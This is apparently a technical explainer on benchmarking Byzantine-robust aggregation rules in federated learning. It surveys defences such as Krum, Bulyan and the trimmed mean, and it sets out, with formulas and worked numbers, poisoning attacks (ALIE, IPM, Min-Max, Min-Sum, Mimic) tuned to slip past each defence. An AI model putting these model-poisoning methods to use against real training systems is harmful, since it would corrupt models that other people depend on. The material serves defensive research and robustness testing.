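# How Byzantine-robust aggregation rules are benchmarked, and which rules hold up

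## How robust aggregation works and how it is tested

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server holds the model, and clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, hold the data. Each client computes on its own records and sends the server only a proposed change to the model, called an update. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks on federated learning, lists next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard and credit ratings for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank among the method's uses.

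Since the server never sees the data, it cannot directly check whether an update is trustworthy. Phone hardware can malfunction, local data can be wrong, and an attacker can take over devices. Researchers call a client that may send anything, through fault or malice, a Byzantine client, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease on the "Byzantine generals problem" in distributed computing. The server combines all the updates into one using an aggregation rule, which in ordinary federated learning is the average. A robust aggregation rule should keep the model usable when a minority of the clients is Byzantine.

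Researchers have proposed many such rules since 2017, but comparing them is hard. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), who introduced the open-source testing library *ByzFL* in a paper of the same name, say that most experimental results come from custom code, each with its own assumptions, threat model and measure of success.

### One round of training

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) describes the training round in a form that covers most of the literature. The server sends the current model, a vector $w_t$ of $d$ parameters, to $n$ clients. Client $i$ computes an update $x_i$ from its own data and sends it back. The server applies the aggregation rule to $x_1,\dots,x_n$, updates the model with the result, and begins the next round.

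What the client computes depends on the training algorithm. Under FedSGD it draws one small random batch of its data (a mini-batch), computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and sends the gradient. The gradient points in the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, so the server steps the other way, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the length of the step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathrm{AGG}(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

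Under FedAvg the client first takes several such steps on its own copy of the model, then sends the difference between that copy and $w_t$. The server adds the aggregate:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \mathrm{AGG}(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

FedAvg needs far fewer rounds of communication because each client does more training between rounds. During that training, the clients' copies of the model can drift apart if their data differ.

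With the plain mean as the aggregation rule, a single client can dictate the outcome. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in a couple of lines. Suppose client $n$ knows what the others have sent and wants the server to arrive at some vector $U$. It sends

$$x_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} x_i$$

and the mean equals $U$ exactly. The same trick defeats any fixed weighted sum, so reweighting the clients is no help unless the server already knows whose weight to set to zero. An attacker who knows nothing about the other updates can still send an enormous vector and drag the mean as far as it likes.

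In a small example from González and colleagues, three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), so the honest mean is (4, 5, 6). A fourth client could move the plain mean to (−100, 0, 0) by sending (−412, −15, −18). The attacker in the ByzFL example instead sends the honest mean with its sign reversed, (−4, −5, −6). The plain mean of all four updates is then (2, 2.5, 3), which is half the honest mean. Under FedSGD that attack would only halve the length of the step without changing its direction, so withstanding it is little evidence that a defence is robust.

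### The classic rules

The simplest robust rules work on one coordinate at a time. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two of them. Under the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the ordinary median of the $n$ values in each coordinate $j$:

$$\mathrm{Median}(x_1,\dots,x_n)_j = \mathrm{median}(x_{1,j},\dots,x_{n,j})$$

Under the trimmed mean, it sorts the values in each coordinate, throws away a fixed share at both ends, usually the $f$ smallest and $f$ largest where $f$ is the assumed number of Byzantine clients, and averages the rest. Writing $x_{(i),j}$ for the $i$-th smallest value:

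$$\mathrm{TrimmedMean}(x_1,\dots,x_n)_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(i),j}$$

In the example, the first coordinates, sorted, are −4, 1, 4 and 7. With $f=1$, the server drops −4 and 7 and averages 1 and 4. Doing the same for the other coordinates gives (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). The median gives the same vector here, because the median of four numbers is the midpoint of the middle two. The server drops the attacker's −4, so the output would be the same if the attacker had sent minus one million. Some error remains because the server cuts from both ends and so also drops the honest 7.

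Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole vectors. The server gives each update a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and adopts the single update with the lowest score:

$$\mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = x_{i^*},\qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of those neighbours. The restriction to near neighbours matters. If the score ran over all the updates, two colluding attackers could beat it: one sends a vector far away, which shifts the centre of the whole cloud, and the other sends that centre, which by construction has the smallest sum of squared distances.

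Multi-Krum averages $m$ low-scoring updates instead of keeping one. Blanchard and colleagues select them one at a time, removing each selected update and rescoring the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe a shortcut that selects the $m$ lowest scores at once. The original paper did not prove that this variant is resilient. Two benchmarks can therefore use the name "Multi-Krum" for slightly different functions.

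The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - x_i\rVert$$

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, built a federated algorithm called RFA on the geometric median, and many later papers use the two names interchangeably. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server approximates it by repeated weighted averaging. The rule tolerates corruption of anything less than half the total weight, but the guarantee weakens as corruption approaches that limit. With a quarter of the weight corrupted, the exact geometric median lies at most three times as far from any reference point, such as the ideal model, as the farthest honest update does. With 45 percent corrupted, the bound rises to eleven times.

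El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, found a weakness in rules that rely on distances between high-dimensional vectors. If honest updates differ by about $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates, they lie roughly $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ apart. An attacker can match them in all but one coordinate and shift that one by about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, and the result will be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other. In a model with a million parameters, that shift is about $1{,}000\,\sigma$.

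Their answer, Bulyan, combines selection with a coordinate-wise step. As *FedGraM* (2025) sets out the procedure, the server runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected $\theta = n-2f$ updates. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the $\beta = \theta - 2f$ selected values closest to their median:

$$\mathrm{Bulyan}(x_1,\dots,x_n)_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{x \in M_j} x_j$$

where $M_j$ is the set of updates that supply those values. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this narrows the attacker's leeway to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Here too versions differ: *A Little Is Enough* (2019) gives the coordinate-wise step as a trimmed mean. Bulyan also needs many honest clients, at least $4f+3$ clients in all.

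Centered clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, discards nobody. The server starts from a guess $v$, normally the aggregate of the previous round, and shortens any update that lies more than a radius $\tau$ away from it:

$$v' = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\,(x_i - v),\qquad c_i = \min\{1,\ \tau/\lVert x_i - v\rVert\}$$

The server can then repeat the step from the new point $v'$. No client can shift the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one step. The result depends heavily on $\tau$ and on the quality of the starting guess. In the four-client example, with $\tau=10$ and a start at (4, 5, 6), one step gives (2.86, 3.58, 4.29). With the same $\tau$ and a start at zero, one step gives (1.51, 1.94, 2.37), which is worse than the plain mean because the only update the server shortens is the honest (7, 8, 9).

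The table below gives the condition that Zhang and colleagues list for each robust rule, what it implies for 20 clients, and the rule's result on the four updates. González and colleagues report only the trimmed-mean result; the others are calculated from the same updates.

| Rule | Condition | Most Byzantine clients among 20 | Output in the example | Distance from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
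| Plain mean | no Byzantine client | 0 | (2, 2.5, 3) | 4.39 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2f + 1 < n | 9 | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) | 2.60 |
| Trimmed mean | 2f + 1 < n | 9 | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) | 2.60 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 8 | (1, 2, 3) | 5.20 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 3 | 2f + 2 < n | 8 | (4, 5, 6) | 0 |
| Geometric median | 2f + 1 < n | 9 | (4, 5, 6) | 0 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 4 | nothing left to average | – |
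| Centered clipping, τ = 10, start (4, 5, 6) | 2f + 1 < n | 9 | (2.86, 3.58, 4.29) | 2.50 |

Krum shuts out the attacker and still lands farther from the honest mean than the plain average does. The three honest updates tie for the lowest score, the tie-break picks the client with the lowest number, and one honest client alone is a poor estimate of three. (Krum's condition also fails here, since one Byzantine client calls for at least five clients in all.)

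The table's results depend on the chosen numbers, so they should not be read as a ranking. The geometric median scores perfectly only because clients 1 and 3 are at equal distances on opposite sides of client 2. If the attacker multiplies its vector by 100, the plain mean moves to (−97, −121.25, −145.5), while the other outputs in the table do not change.

### Three simple attacks

Most benchmarks include some version of Gaussian noise, sign flipping and label flipping. In their usual benchmark form, all three are untargeted attacks, meant to lower overall accuracy.

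Gaussian noise is the crudest attack, and papers use the name for different things. Li and colleagues add random noise with mean 0.1 and variance 0.1 to an otherwise honest update. Zhang and colleagues replace the honest update with pure noise drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. The strength of either attack depends on how large the noise is relative to an honest update.

In sign flipping, the Byzantine client reverses the sign of its update and sends $-\lambda x_i$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack. This pushes the model toward higher loss. A client that reverses its own update doesn't need to know anyone else's. The ByzFL example instead reverses the mean of the honest updates. Under FedAvg, Li and colleagues have the client flip the sign at every local step, so its copy of the model moves far in the wrong direction before it sends an update.

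In a label-flipping attack, a malicious client changes the labels in its training data but otherwise follows the training protocol. In a task with $L$ classes numbered from 0, it relabels class $l$ as $L-l-1$, so among the ten handwritten digits every 0 becomes a 9 and every 3 becomes a 6. Zhang and colleagues also describe variants that use random new labels or one fixed target label. The fixed-label variant can be used for a targeted attack.

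Subtler attacks keep malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones to avoid detection. Examples include ALIE (from *A Little Is Enough*), inner product manipulation (IPM) and attacks that optimise their updates against the defence.

### What goes into one benchmark number

Nearly all of these tests are simulations. Researchers split a public dataset among simulated clients, make some of the clients Byzantine, train a model, and measure the final model's accuracy on test examples.

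How researchers split the data among clients matters a great deal. In an IID (independent and identically distributed) split, they distribute the training set at random, so every client holds roughly the same mix of classes. Real clients' data is seldom this even. Researchers usually imitate uneven data with a Dirichlet split. For each class $l$, they draw $n$ shares that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$, and client $k$ receives the share $p_{l,k}$ of that class. A large $\alpha$ makes the shares nearly equal, while a small $\alpha$ gives a few clients almost all of the class. Li and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$, which leaves every client without some of the classes. Zhang and colleagues use a milder setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, and both papers call the result "non-IID".

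Most robust rules rely on honest clients sending similar updates, but the updates are less similar when clients hold different kinds of data. A client that holds only images of cats and trucks sends an update unlike the others, and the server may discard it as an outlier even though the client is honest. Some researchers therefore mix or group the updates before aggregation, with methods such as bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing.

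ByzFL lets the user define a whole experiment in one configuration file. The sample file that González and colleagues give also works as a checklist of what a reader should want to know about any published result.

| Choice | Value in the sample file |
|---|---|
| Dataset and model | MNIST (images of handwritten digits), small convolutional network |
| Data split | "gamma similarity", a further way to control unevenness, at 1.0, 0.66 and 0.33 |
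| Training algorithm | FedAvg, 5 local steps, 60% of clients per round, 800 rounds |
| Client settings | batch size 25, momentum 0.9, learning rate 0.1 with cuts at rounds 200 and 400 |
| Number of clients | 10 honest clients, plus the Byzantine ones |
| Corruption fraction | 1 to 4 Byzantine clients, or 9% to 29% |
| Attack and strength | sign flipping and ALIE, both at default strength |
| Rule and settings | median and trimmed mean, after clipping updates to length 2 |
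| Seeds | 3 |
| Accuracy | measured every 50 rounds |

Even this small file requires 144 training runs: four levels of corruption, three data splits, two rules, two attacks and three random seeds. Runs are repeated with different seeds because the starting model and the order of the batches are random, and a two-point gap between rules may disappear on a repeat. Every further dataset or attack multiplies the total, so researchers cut back somewhere, and groups differ in what they cut.

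Some of the entries can exclude a rule outright. Bulyan tolerates at most 4 Byzantine clients among 20, so a test with 5 is outside its range. The share of clients that take part in each round also matters, because a random subset may contain a Byzantine majority even when the whole population does not. Li and colleagues have all the clients take part for this reason. If 5 of 20 clients are Byzantine and the server draws 5 clients at random each round, the attackers hold the majority in about 7% of rounds, and no rule in the table above has a guarantee for those rounds.

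Some studies report accuracy at the end of training, and others report the highest accuracy reached along the way. If a model reaches 90% by round 300 but falls to 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes, by the end of training at round 800, its reported accuracy could be either 10% or 90%. ByzFL records the highest accuracy under each attack and then takes the lowest of these as the rule's worst-case accuracy. Using the highest accuracy overstates the robustness of a rule that fails late, because a real server under attack has no reliable signal to stop at round 300.

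### Why proofs do not settle the matter

Most of the classic rules come with a theorem, and one might hope to read the ranking off the theorems. Their conditions stand in the way. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient $g$, provided that the honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution and that their noise is small enough:

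$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g\rVert$$

Here $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical error of one client's whole gradient, and $\eta(n,f)$ (not the learning rate) is a factor that grows with the number of clients and attackers. For 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, the paper's formula gives about 11.6, so the typical error must stay below about a twelfth of the length of the true gradient. A client whose mini-batch gives an error as large as the gradient would need a batch about 134 times bigger. The gradient also shrinks towards zero as training approaches a good model, so the condition must eventually fail unless the noise shrinks too. Blanchard and colleagues therefore promise only that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", and inside that region the attackers can exploit the noise.

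Yin and colleagues give more precise guarantees. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, they show that the trimmed mean's error shrinks at the fastest rate any method could achieve under attack as the amount of data grows. The median comes close, with one extra error term that shrinks as each client holds more data. Their analysis assumes IID data and gradients with bounded variance and no extreme skew or tails. Pillutla and colleagues prove that RFA converges for least-squares regression on IID data, a much simpler setting than training a deep network on uneven data. Rates of this kind also leave out constant factors, so practitioners cannot use them to predict which of two rules will reach 80% accuracy on a given dataset and which will stall at 50%.

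Karimireddy and colleagues show that the gap between assumption and practice causes errors even without an attacker. In one example, an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but Krum and the median always return +1 or −1, however many clients there are. A more realistic example uses a version of MNIST in which one digit makes up half the data, another a quarter, and so on. The median, the geometric median and Krum keep choosing gradients typical of the two most common digits, and the model never learns the other eight.

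They also prove a limit that holds for every rule that does not track individual clients from one round to the next, including all the classic rules above. In each round, an attacker can add a push too small for the server to distinguish from ordinary noise, and over many rounds these pushes add up. Even on an easy, strongly convex problem, the remaining error is at least of the order of the corruption fraction times the variance of the gradients, no matter how long training runs. The theorem does not establish how much accuracy is lost on a real network. Experiments can measure that loss, but only for the attacks they include.

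## The attacks that defeated the first published tests

The papers that proposed Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean for distributed learning tested them against only a handful of attacks, and the rules did well. By March 2019 two other research groups had broken all four, in most cases with malicious updates much smaller than those in the original tests.

### How the first papers tested their rules

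Blanchard and colleagues at first offered only theory for Krum, then added experiments in the conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). The experiments used MNIST and spambase, a set of 4,601 emails for training spam filters. The MNIST model was a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, and a third of the workers (the early literature's usual word for clients) were Byzantine. Zhang and colleagues trace the Gaussian noise attack to this work. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes the paper's other attack, which Blanchard and colleagues called "omniscient". The attacker sends the opposite of the gradient, greatly scaled up.

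The conference's three reviewers raised several problems with the experiments, including that Krum did worse than plain averaging when no workers attacked. One reviewer pointed out that training on datasets this small doesn't need to be distributed, and suggested CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The same reviewer objected that $m$ in the Multi-Krum test was the exact number of honest workers, which a real server would not know. None of the three asked whether attackers could do more harm by sending a shorter or better-aimed vector.

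For the median and the trimmed mean, Xie and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues used label flipping.

El Mhamdi and colleagues built a harder test for Bulyan in 2018, using the one-coordinate weakness they had found in distance-based rules. Their attacker averages the honest updates, estimates the largest change to one coordinate that the server's rule would still accept, and has every Byzantine worker send the average with that change. They ran it on an MNIST network with about 80,000 parameters and a CIFAR-10 network with about a million.

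The attack was tested against Krum and the medoid, which is the submitted update with the smallest total distance to the others. It used 27 Byzantine workers out of 57 on MNIST and 18 out of 39 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the attack stopped after 50 epochs (passes through the training data), but the models had not recovered 950 epochs later. On CIFAR-10 Krum's accuracy fell by 33%, and the medoid never produced a useful model.

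Bulyan then matched the average of the honest gradients on both datasets with 9 Byzantine workers among 39, the most its conditions allow. This is limited evidence of its robustness, because the attack was tailored to Krum and exploits the weakness that Bulyan's coordinate-wise step closes. The learning rate also affected the results. On MNIST, Krum and the medoid failed with an initial rate of 1 but survived the same attack at 0.2, though they learned slowly.

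### ALIE: hiding inside the honest spread

All these tests except label flipping relied on a large change somewhere in the update. *A Little Is Enough* (the source of the name ALIE) used small changes instead. Honest updates scatter around their mean because each worker draws different mini-batches. If the attackers place their values inside that scatter, with some honest values farther from the mean on the same side, a rule that discards extremes will discard those honest values instead of the attackers'.

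Take 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and look at one coordinate, where the honest values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A majority of 20 is 11. The attackers supply 5, so they need 6 honest clients to lie beyond the value they send. Six out of 15 honest clients is 40%, which leaves 60% on the near side. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the attackers want the point below which 60% of it lies, and that is $\mu + 0.25\sigma$. All five send this value, and they do the same in every other coordinate. In the general form that Zhang and colleagues give, with $\Phi$ the normal distribution function:

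$$z_{\max} = \max\left\{z : \Phi(z) < \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}\right\}$$

For this example the bound is 9/15, or 0.6. The formula in the 2019 preprint instead divides by all 20 clients, even though the six must come from the 15 honest ones, and gives a bound of 0.7 and a shift of $0.52\sigma$. A benchmark that follows the preprint therefore runs "ALIE" at twice the strength of one that follows the later formula.

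Suppose five attackers all send a value $0.25\sigma$ above the honest mean. With the 15 honest values at their expected positions, nine lie below the attackers' value and six above it, so the median of all 20 is exactly what the attackers sent, a shift of $0.25\sigma$. The trimmed mean, which drops five values at each end, moves by about $0.13\sigma$, and the plain mean by only $0.06\sigma$. The honest mean of 15 clients is off by about $0.26\sigma$ in a typical round, but that error changes direction from round to round and largely cancels out, while the attackers push the same way every time.

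Krum does worse. If squared distance is measured in units of the sum of the variances over all coordinates, two honest updates in a large model whose coordinates vary independently are about 2 units apart. A malicious update near the centre of the honest ones is only about 1 unit from each of them, and at distance zero from its four copies. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 13 nearest neighbours, so the malicious update scores about 9 (four zeros and nine ones) and an honest update about 21 (five ones and eight twos). The server adopts the update with the lowest score, which is the attackers' vector.

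The experiments in *A Little Is Enough*, which used 51 workers and the same two network designs as the Bulyan paper, support this ordering. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model reached 59.6% accuracy. With 20% of the workers corrupt and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative losses, since accuracy can't fall 66 points from 59.6%, so the final accuracies were roughly 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its selection step can raise the attackers' share from 24% of all the workers to 48% of the selected set.

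Plain averaging, which has no defence, did best. But one more attacker sending an enormous vector would have ruined it, and the paper proposes adding such an attacker to the original attack. The result shows that a robust rule can do worse than plain averaging when the attack is suited to that rule.

The dataset also affects how much a given shift lowers accuracy. In a preliminary run with no defence, the experimenters moved every worker's parameters by half a standard deviation. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. The published version of *A Little Is Enough* added CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and reported that fewer than 25% of the workers could cut accuracy by half on all three datasets.

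One reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* objected that the result might be "somehow a tautology", because the paper attacks the defences outside their assumptions. The objection has some merit, since the attack needs more noise than Krum's proof allows. But that much noise is normal late in training, so a defence that fails under it gives no protection in ordinary use.

### IPM: reversing the direction

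Xie and colleagues made the complaint about assumptions more precise. They argued that the existing theorems bound the wrong quantity, the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient. For the loss to fall, the aggregate must point in roughly the same direction as the gradient, so their inner product must be positive. Late in training the gradient is small, so an aggregate can be very close to it and still point the opposite way.

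Their attack, inner product manipulation (IPM), has every Byzantine client send the honest mean $\bar g$ multiplied by $-\varepsilon$. With 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, the plain mean becomes

$$\frac{15\,\bar g - 5\,\varepsilon\,\bar g}{20} = (0.75 - 0.25\,\varepsilon)\,\bar g$$

The same named attack can be mild or severe depending on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the aggregate is 0.625 times the honest mean, so the server still steps in the right direction, and a learning rate 1.6 times higher would undo the attack completely. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the aggregate is zero and training stops. At $\varepsilon = 100$, it is −24.25 times the honest mean, and the server takes a very large step in the wrong direction.

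Xie and colleagues illustrate an attack on the median with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, so the median of the five values is −0.1, an honest value with the wrong sign. More extreme values would not help the attackers, because the median stays the same as long as both of their values are below the honest ones. Xie and colleagues also prove that attackers just short of a majority can reverse the median's expected output if every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{h-1}$, where $h$ is the number of honest workers. With 13 honest workers, this threshold is about $0.29\sigma$.

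Attackers have to stay close to the honest workers' values to defeat Krum. In the paper's example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each attacker scores 0.0244, because its nearest neighbours are the two other attackers, which sent the same value, and two honest workers with values close to it. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum picks −0.1, though the honest mean is about 0.22.

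Xie and colleagues tested both cases on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, repeated each run ten times, and let the model train for a while before the attack began. With 12 attackers against the median, training failed at $\varepsilon = 10$ and at 0.1, and it stalled when the attackers sent zeros. With 11 attackers against Krum, training failed at small values of $\varepsilon$ and at 1, but Krum withstood $\varepsilon = 10$. These are the largest numbers of attackers that the two rules are supposed to tolerate, so the experiment shows that the guarantees do not protect training at their limit. It does not show what happens when only two of the 25 workers are attackers.

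The paper also explains why the earlier tests missed all this. The "omniscient" attack on Krum was in effect IPM with a very large $\varepsilon$, the one version that Krum easily rejects. An effective attack puts all the bad gradients on one side of the honest ones, but label flipping probably produced them on both sides, so they partly cancelled in the median.

### Attacks that search for their own strength

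Both ALIE and IPM leave the attacker with a number to choose. The next group of attacks finds it by search.

Minghong Fang and colleagues proposed theirs in 2020, with versions for different aggregation rules. Zhang and colleagues set out the version for Krum. The Byzantine clients first train honestly and average their own results to estimate whether each parameter is about to rise or fall. Writing $s$ for the vector of those signs (+1 or −1), they build a model that moves the other way:

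$$w_{\text{mal}} = w_{\text{global}} - \lambda s$$

They then run Krum on the vectors they hold and look for a value of $\lambda$ at which it would select the crafted model. If no value works, they add more copies of the crafted model, which gives each copy more close neighbours and so a lower score. The attackers must know or guess the aggregation rule, but they do not need to see what the honest clients send.

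Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr's attacks of 2021, Min-Max and Min-Sum, work the other way round: the attacker can do without the rule but, in the standard form, sees the honest updates. It starts from the honest mean and moves a distance $\gamma$ along a harmful direction $p$:

$$x_{\text{mal}} = \bar g + \gamma p$$

The direction can be the reversed mean scaled to length one, the reversed signs of the mean, or the negative of the standard deviation in each coordinate. Under Min-Max the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which the malicious update is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

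$$\max_i \lVert x_{\text{mal}} - x_i\rVert \le \max_{i,j}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

Under Min-Sum the malicious update's total squared distance to the honest updates must not exceed the largest such total for any honest client:

$$\sum_i \lVert x_{\text{mal}} - x_i\rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

Any server that filters on distance alone then has to throw out an honest client before it can justify throwing out an attacker.

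The table shows how much difference the search makes in the 20-client example. It assumes the same large model with independent coordinates, attackers who know the honest mean and spread, and a shift along the standard deviations. All values are calculated from the formulas, and the last row gives the largest shift at which Krum would still select the malicious update.

| How the attackers set the shift | Shift per coordinate | Effect on the plain mean |
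|---|---|---|
| ALIE, formula in Zhang and colleagues | 0.25σ | 0.06σ |
| ALIE, formula in the 2019 preprint | 0.52σ | 0.13σ |
| Min-Sum | 0.97σ | 0.24σ |
| Min-Max | 1.03σ | 0.26σ |
| Limit for Krum | 1.40σ | 0.35σ |

An attacker who uses the ALIE formula against Krum is leaving more than four fifths of the available shift unused.

In the Mimic attack, every Byzantine client copies the update of one chosen honest client, so there is no attack strength to set. Each copy is a normal update, so the server has no outlier to filter. In a plain mean of 20 clients, five attackers and their target together hold 30% of the weight, whereas the target would hold under 7% in a mean of the 15 honest clients alone. On IID data, Krum selects the target's update because its five copies are at distance zero, which lowers its score to about 16 in the units above, against 26 for the other honest clients. This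 does little harm while all the clients hold similar data, but if the target holds only two of ten classes, over-weighting it pulls the model toward those two.

### Why a default setting is a weak baseline

Many papers fix the strength of each attack in advance and use it against every rule. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) is a typical example, using ALIE at one standard deviation and IPM at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With 5 attackers among 20 workers, that IPM setting leaves the plain mean at 0.725 times the honest mean, so plain averaging would pass the test.

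The median would also look better than it should if it were tested only at a small $\varepsilon$. Suppose the honest mean in some coordinate is a tenth of the standard deviation $\sigma$, as can happen late in training. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the median is about $-0.01\sigma$, which has the wrong sign but is so small that the model barely moves. At $\varepsilon = 100$ it is about $-0.33\sigma$, which also has the wrong sign and is more than three times as large as the honest mean. Krum is instead weak against small $\varepsilon$, so no single value is a severe test of both rules.

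The best factor for the attacker changes during training, even against a single rule. In the same 20-client model, Krum accepts IPM vectors up to a factor of about 0.4 when the honest mean has the same length as one client's typical noise. Once the mean has shrunk to a tenth of the noise, Krum accepts factors up to about 13. An attack that keeps the factor at 0.1 is therefore somewhat weak early in training and nearly useless by the end.

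ALIE has a similar problem with rules that work coordinate by coordinate. Its formula keeps the attackers well inside the honest spread, which makes sense if the server measures distances, but the trimmed mean doesn't measure them. If all five attackers instead send values far below everyone else's, the server drops those five values and the five highest honest ones, then averages the ten lowest honest values. The result is off by about $0.52\sigma$, four times the shift that the ALIE formula achieves.

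The original ALIE experiments used a stronger attack than the preprint's own formula gives. For 12 corrupt workers among 51, the formula gives about $0.6\sigma$, but the tests used $1\sigma$ on CIFAR-10 and $1.5\sigma$ on MNIST. *A Little Is Enough* justifies the larger values with an example of 24 attackers among 50, where the formula allows $1.75\sigma$. Rerunning ALIE with the formula's value therefore produces a milder attack than the one behind the famous results, and surviving it is weak evidence that a defence is robust. For this reason, later libraries such as ByzFL search for the attack factor automatically.

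The old attack settings are even weaker on non-IID data. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on unreliable data, re-examines ALIE and IPM, two 2019 attacks designed for IID data. Honest updates spread out more on non-IID data, so an attacker who scales the attack to that wider spread can send more harmful updates without standing out. With this recalibration, ALIE and IPM often did more damage than the newer Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks across several ways of splitting the data. The finding undercuts the usual assumption that a newer attack makes a harder test, and it casts doubt on non-IID results from studies that kept the IID settings.

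*Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) describes an attack that exploits the structure of the network, which none of the attacks above considers. Some weights affect a network's output far more than others. The attackers locate these sensitive weights with a pruning method, which finds the weights a network can do without. They make large changes to the few sensitive weights and add small shifts everywhere else that build up over many rounds. The large changes are meant to get past rules based on overall distance, since changing a few coordinates hardly lengthens the vector. The small shifts are meant to get past rules that look for outliers in each coordinate.

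They tested the attack on eight defences, including Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean, centered clipping and RFA, without adjusting it to any of them. The clients also used momentum, a running average of past gradients that reduces noise and so makes attacks harder. Test accuracy still fell by up to 55% on IID data, and some models diverged on non-IID data. The 55% figure is a maximum over many settings and doesn't show the typical drop, but most older defences had never been tested against this kind of attack.

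### How much should the attacker know?

The case for adaptive attacks, those designed or tuned against the particular rule in use, is that a claim of Byzantine robustness covers the worst vector anyone could send, including one from an attacker who has read the paper. El Mhamdi and colleagues give their adversary complete knowledge of the system because safety-critical settings call for worst-case analysis. Results since 2017 support them. Krum, for example, passed a test with long vectors and later failed one with short vectors, though the rule had not changed.

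The common reply is that no real attacker has this information. Someone who has taken over five phones can see what those phones compute, but the other clients send their updates only to the server. IPM, Min-Max, Min-Sum and most benchmark versions of ALIE assume the attacker knows the mean of the honest updates. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* calls specialised non-IID attacks "often impractical", partly because they rely on access to gradients. The same objection applies to any version of ALIE or IPM that reads the honest mean directly.

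The reply is weak on IID data. The corrupted clients hold data from the same distribution as everyone else, so their own honest updates are a fair sample of all honest updates. El Mhamdi and colleagues noted in 2018 that their attacker could compute its own gradient estimate instead of spying on other clients, and *A Little Is Enough* presented this as an advantage of its attack. In the 20-client example, a mean estimated from five clients is off by about $0.45\sigma$ in each coordinate, which is more than the ALIE shift itself. But this error is random and tends to cancel over the rounds. It also raises the malicious update's Krum score only from about 9 to 11, compared with 22 for an honest update, so Krum still selects the malicious one.

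The objection is stronger on non-IID data, because five clients with unusual data will misjudge both the mean and the spread of the others, and the error repeats every round. There is little evidence on how much this weakens the attack. Özfatura and colleagues assume in their main experiments that the attacker can predict honest gradients accurately. In a separate test without that knowledge, attackers working only from their own data did equally well, and sometimes better.

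The less informed version of the attack sometimes does more damage, which is a problem for both sides of the dispute. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker as knowledge grows. If a less informed version does more damage, the fully informed version was not the worst case, and a defence that withstood it may still fail against an attacker who knows less.

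## Momentum, learning rate and tuning: the 736-configuration study

ALIE and IPM exploit the spread that mini-batch noise creates among honest updates. A defender can use a stricter aggregation rule or reduce that spread. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) used momentum computed by the clients to reduce the spread. They tested this in 736 training configurations with five seeds each, or 3,680 runs.

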